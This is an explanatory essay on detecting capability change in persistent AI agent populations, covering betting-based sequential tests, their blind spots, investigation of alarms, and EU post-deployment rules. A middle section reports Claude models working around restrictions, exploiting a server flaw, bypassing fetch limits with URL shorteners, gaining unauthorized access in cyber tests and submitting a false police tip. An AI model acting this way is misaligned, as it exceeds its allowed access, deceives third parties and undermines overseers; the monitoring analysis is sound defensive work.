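One way to build such a test is to place imaginary bets. Suppose an agent has long succeeded at a task in 20 percent of attempts, and the operator wants to know whether the rate has risen to 40 percent. The operator starts with a stake of 1. After each success the stake is multiplied by 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 2, and after each failure by 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is

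0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1

The expected stake therefore stays at 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. Statisticians call such a running total an e-process. The operator raises the alarm when the stake reaches 1/α.

If the success rate really has risen to 40 percent, the logarithm of the stake grows by an average of

0.4 × ln 2 + 0.6 × ln 0.75 ≈ 0.105

per attempt. The stake then reaches 100 after about ln 100 ÷ 0.105 = 44 attempts. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) uses the same formula for a case with weaker evidence, 0.05 per observation, and gets about 92 observations. A lower false-alarm rate means a longer wait:

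| Chance of ever raising a false alarm | Stake needed | Approximate attempts to detect the rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 20 | 29 |
| 1% | 100 | 44 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 66 |
| 0.005% | 20,000 | 95 |

The last row is for an operator who monitors 200 abilities and wants at most a 1 percent chance of any false alarm among them. At 20 attempts per ability each week, detection would take nearly five weeks instead of just over two. The longer wait seems worthwhile to eliminate about 104 false alarms a year, unless the ability is dangerous enough that three weeks matter. Operators could accept more false alarms for a few dangerous abilities and fewer for the rest.

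Comparisons with other detectors also show some delay. In *What Changed?* (2026), a betting test raised no false alarms but took 20 percent longer to detect changes. The comparison used only ten runs for each kind of data stream, and all the streams were artificial. Farran's monitor detected changes about as often as the best alternatives, but took much longer when the change was local. A new ability may well be local, improving an agent's work on only one kind of task, which is a reason to test abilities separately instead of tracking one average score.

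### Where sequential tests go wrong

The bets have to match the size of the change. If the success rate in the example rises only to 25 percent, the stake shrinks on average and the alarm will probably never sound. The operator can spread the stake over several possible rates, but this slows detection somewhat.

Operators also have to choose what to measure. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) warns that a poorly chosen measure may have little or no chance of detecting a change. It proposes using past data to learn what to watch for. Betting tests allow this as long as the operator fixes each bet before seeing the result it applies to. This could help a monitor adapt to developments that nobody planned to measure, but only if the change leaves some trace in the data.

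A long period without change also delays detection, because failures gradually shrink the stake. After 1,000 attempts at the old 20 percent success rate, the typical stake is so small that the monitor would need about 920 more attempts to detect a rise to 40 percent.

The operator can start new bets at regular intervals so that some are always recent, but each new bet adds another chance of a false alarm. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) explains that the guarantee for a single e-process doesn't automatically apply to the maximum or sum of several restarted ones. The operator has to divide the permitted false-alarm rate among the bets or settle for controlling the average time between false alarms.

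The same paper describes how a moving baseline can hide a change. Once the baseline period falls entirely after the change, both sets of results reflect it and the difference disappears. An agent that improves by one percentage point a week might never trigger a week-to-week alarm, yet would gain 52 points in a year. At least one comparison should therefore use the frozen system from the start of the run as its baseline.

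All of these guarantees also depend on assumptions that agent populations may violate. For example, ten agents using the same new skill file don't provide ten independent observations. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports a severe case of violated assumptions, in which one family of sequential detectors raised an alarm in all 135 runs on real forecasting data, at every threshold tested. The paper recommends that anyone who deploys such a method also report how often it raises alarms on data known to be clean. Control populations could supply some of that data.

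### Investigating a flag

General measures, such as compression or new evolutionary activity, can show a change that none of the 200 tests covers, but an investigator still has to work out what happened. The investigator would look up the artifact's lineage, read the transcripts in which agents used it, and rerun the frozen system with and without it. If the artifact enables something new, the investigator can write a test for that ability and run it on older frozen systems to find out when the ability first appeared.

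This takes skilled people's time. Language models can do some of the sorting, though they may share blind spots with the agents they are checking.

Operators should decide beforehand what an alarm will trigger. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* describes harm caused by the automatic response to alarms, and notes that none of the detection methods it discusses includes a response that limits the harm from a false alarm. A sensible first response would be to save a snapshot of the system and temporarily stop other agents from copying the artifact. This slows a takeover and is easy to undo. Deleting every agent that tests positive would lose evidence and favor any that the test had missed.

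### The October 2026 incidents

Anthropic's recent investigations show how important it is to know which logs exist and to search them promptly. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude models working on real websites had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get around limits in a tool for fetching pages. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

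On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model had been assigned to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description. The site's records list the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

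The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on October 7, the date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model submitted the form, a delay that includes both detecting the incident and reporting it. OpenLife's experiment lasted about 84 days, so with a similar delay its researchers would have learned about an incident on the first day only as the experiment was ending.

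Models could already fill in web forms, so the false tip isn't evidence of capability growth. Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to Claude's tendency to work around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. A test of new abilities would not have caught that tendency, but a rule requiring approval before an agent submits anything to a real website might have.

An earlier investigation shows how a search can miss relevant logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases where Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic first used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts from tests where it believed Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic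 noticed these in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found that they included a fourth incident from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent. Claude reviewed those and found no further cases as severe. A person reading one transcript a minute would have needed about 77 working years, so the review had to be automated.

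This search worked because Anthropic had kept the transcripts and knew what it was looking for. Web addresses are a good sign of internet access, but there is no equally simple sign of a new ability. Operators of a persistent population should at least keep a complete list of where agents' logs are, so that a search doesn't leave any out.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a faster safeguard that Anthropic has also added, a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes a test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. According to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026), the company also stopped giving models live web access in internal evaluations after the October report. These measures reduce the delay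 in responding to known dangers almost to zero, but they don't detect an agent becoming better at its ordinary work.

### What developers must do after deployment

Anthropic publishes a system card with each model release and a risk report every three to six months. The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out more detailed expectations for the most powerful general-purpose models. The code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that developers may show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways. The EU's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

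Several of the code's measures correspond to parts of the monitor. Developers who sign the code agree to keep monitoring models after release, to run lighter tests at chosen trigger points, and to include open-ended testing for unexpected behavior and emergent properties. They also agree not to train models on outside evaluators' test runs without permission, which helps keep those tests held out.

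CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, writes that the full risk assessment applies before major decisions such as releasing a new model or significantly updating an existing one. It's less clear what happens when an agent changes itself. Under the code, developers must update their report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe their case for its safety no longer holds. The code's examples include material changes in capability from additional tools and changes in how other software uses the model. A tool an agent wrote for itself could plausibly qualify.

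However, a developer that deliberately changes a model on the market must complete the new assessment before the change reaches users. For other changes, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds for an update. An agent's edits to its own skills don't look like a deliberate change to the model, so they would probably trigger a reassessment only after someone noticed their effects.

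The deadlines for reporting serious incidents also run from when the developer learns of its model's involvement. Developers have two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for several other harms. The false police tip probably wouldn't count as a serious incident. But if a developer took a similar time, 80 days, to discover its model's involvement in one that did, it could still report the incident on time.

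This rule has a practical reason, since nobody can report an event they don't know about. According to the code, developers also need to track relevant information before serious incidents occur, because it may otherwise be lost or overwritten. Still, the deadlines do not limit how long detection may take.

Developers must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless an exception applies, such as when the model's capabilities haven't changed. A 12-week experiment like OpenLife could run twice between updates, and a developer would need good monitoring to know whether the exception applied.

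The harder problem is that the code applies to companies that provide models, but artifacts often accumulate in systems that other companies run. Developers who deploy their own agents must monitor the model as part of the systems they deploy. But when a customer builds an agent population on a rented model, the developer may never see the agents' skill library, and the developer's commitments under the code don't bind the customer.

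Developers could close some of this gap through the trigger points they choose. The code's examples include elapsed time, computing power and the tools or access a model has. A developer or customer could also count the changes agents make to their own artifacts, and retest a population after, say, every 1,000. This would be easy to automate with a lineage record, although a corrected spelling mistake would count as much as a new chess engine.
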